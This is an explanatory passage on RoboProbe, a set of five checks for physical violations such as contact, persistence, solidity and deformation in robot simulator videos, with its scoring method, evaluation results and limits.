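Some learned simulators produce only video. For these, *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents five checks that combine tracking and 3D reconstruction with models that interpret images.

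| Violation | What the check looks for |
|---|---|
| Contact | An object that starts to move before the robot touches it |
| Persistence | An object that vanishes, duplicates or appears from nowhere |
| Solidity | An object that passes through a surface or becomes embedded in it |
| Robot deformation | A robot link that bends or stretches |
| Object deformation | A rigid object that changes shape or appearance |

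The check for robot deformation needs no forces or masses. It tracks points on a link in 3D and finds the single rotation and shift that best fit their movement since a reference frame. Each point's score is its distance from where that rigid movement would place it, divided by the link's length. For example, a point on a 30 cm link that is 3 cm from its expected position scores 0.1. The check takes the 90th percentile over the points, so that a few tracking errors don't dominate, and then the highest value over the frames.

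Yang and colleagues tested the checks on 761 generated videos that two people had labelled. The checks' average AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.828 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon when it judged sampled frames alone. Before discussion, the two people agreed on 86% to 95% of the videos, depending on the violation, so some labels are uncertain. The checks also ranked the five video generators in the same order as people did, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening if the order were random.

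Ranking videos is easier than deciding which ones to reject. The contact and persistence scores depend partly on how a video ranks within its batch. The worst video in a flawless batch can rank the same as the worst in a batch full of violations, and a fixed limit would flag both. To use these scores to flag bad videos, an engineer should rank each new video against a fixed reference set. Checking force limits requires data other than video, because a gripper squeezing a rigid block with 5 newtons can look the same on video as one squeezing it with 500.
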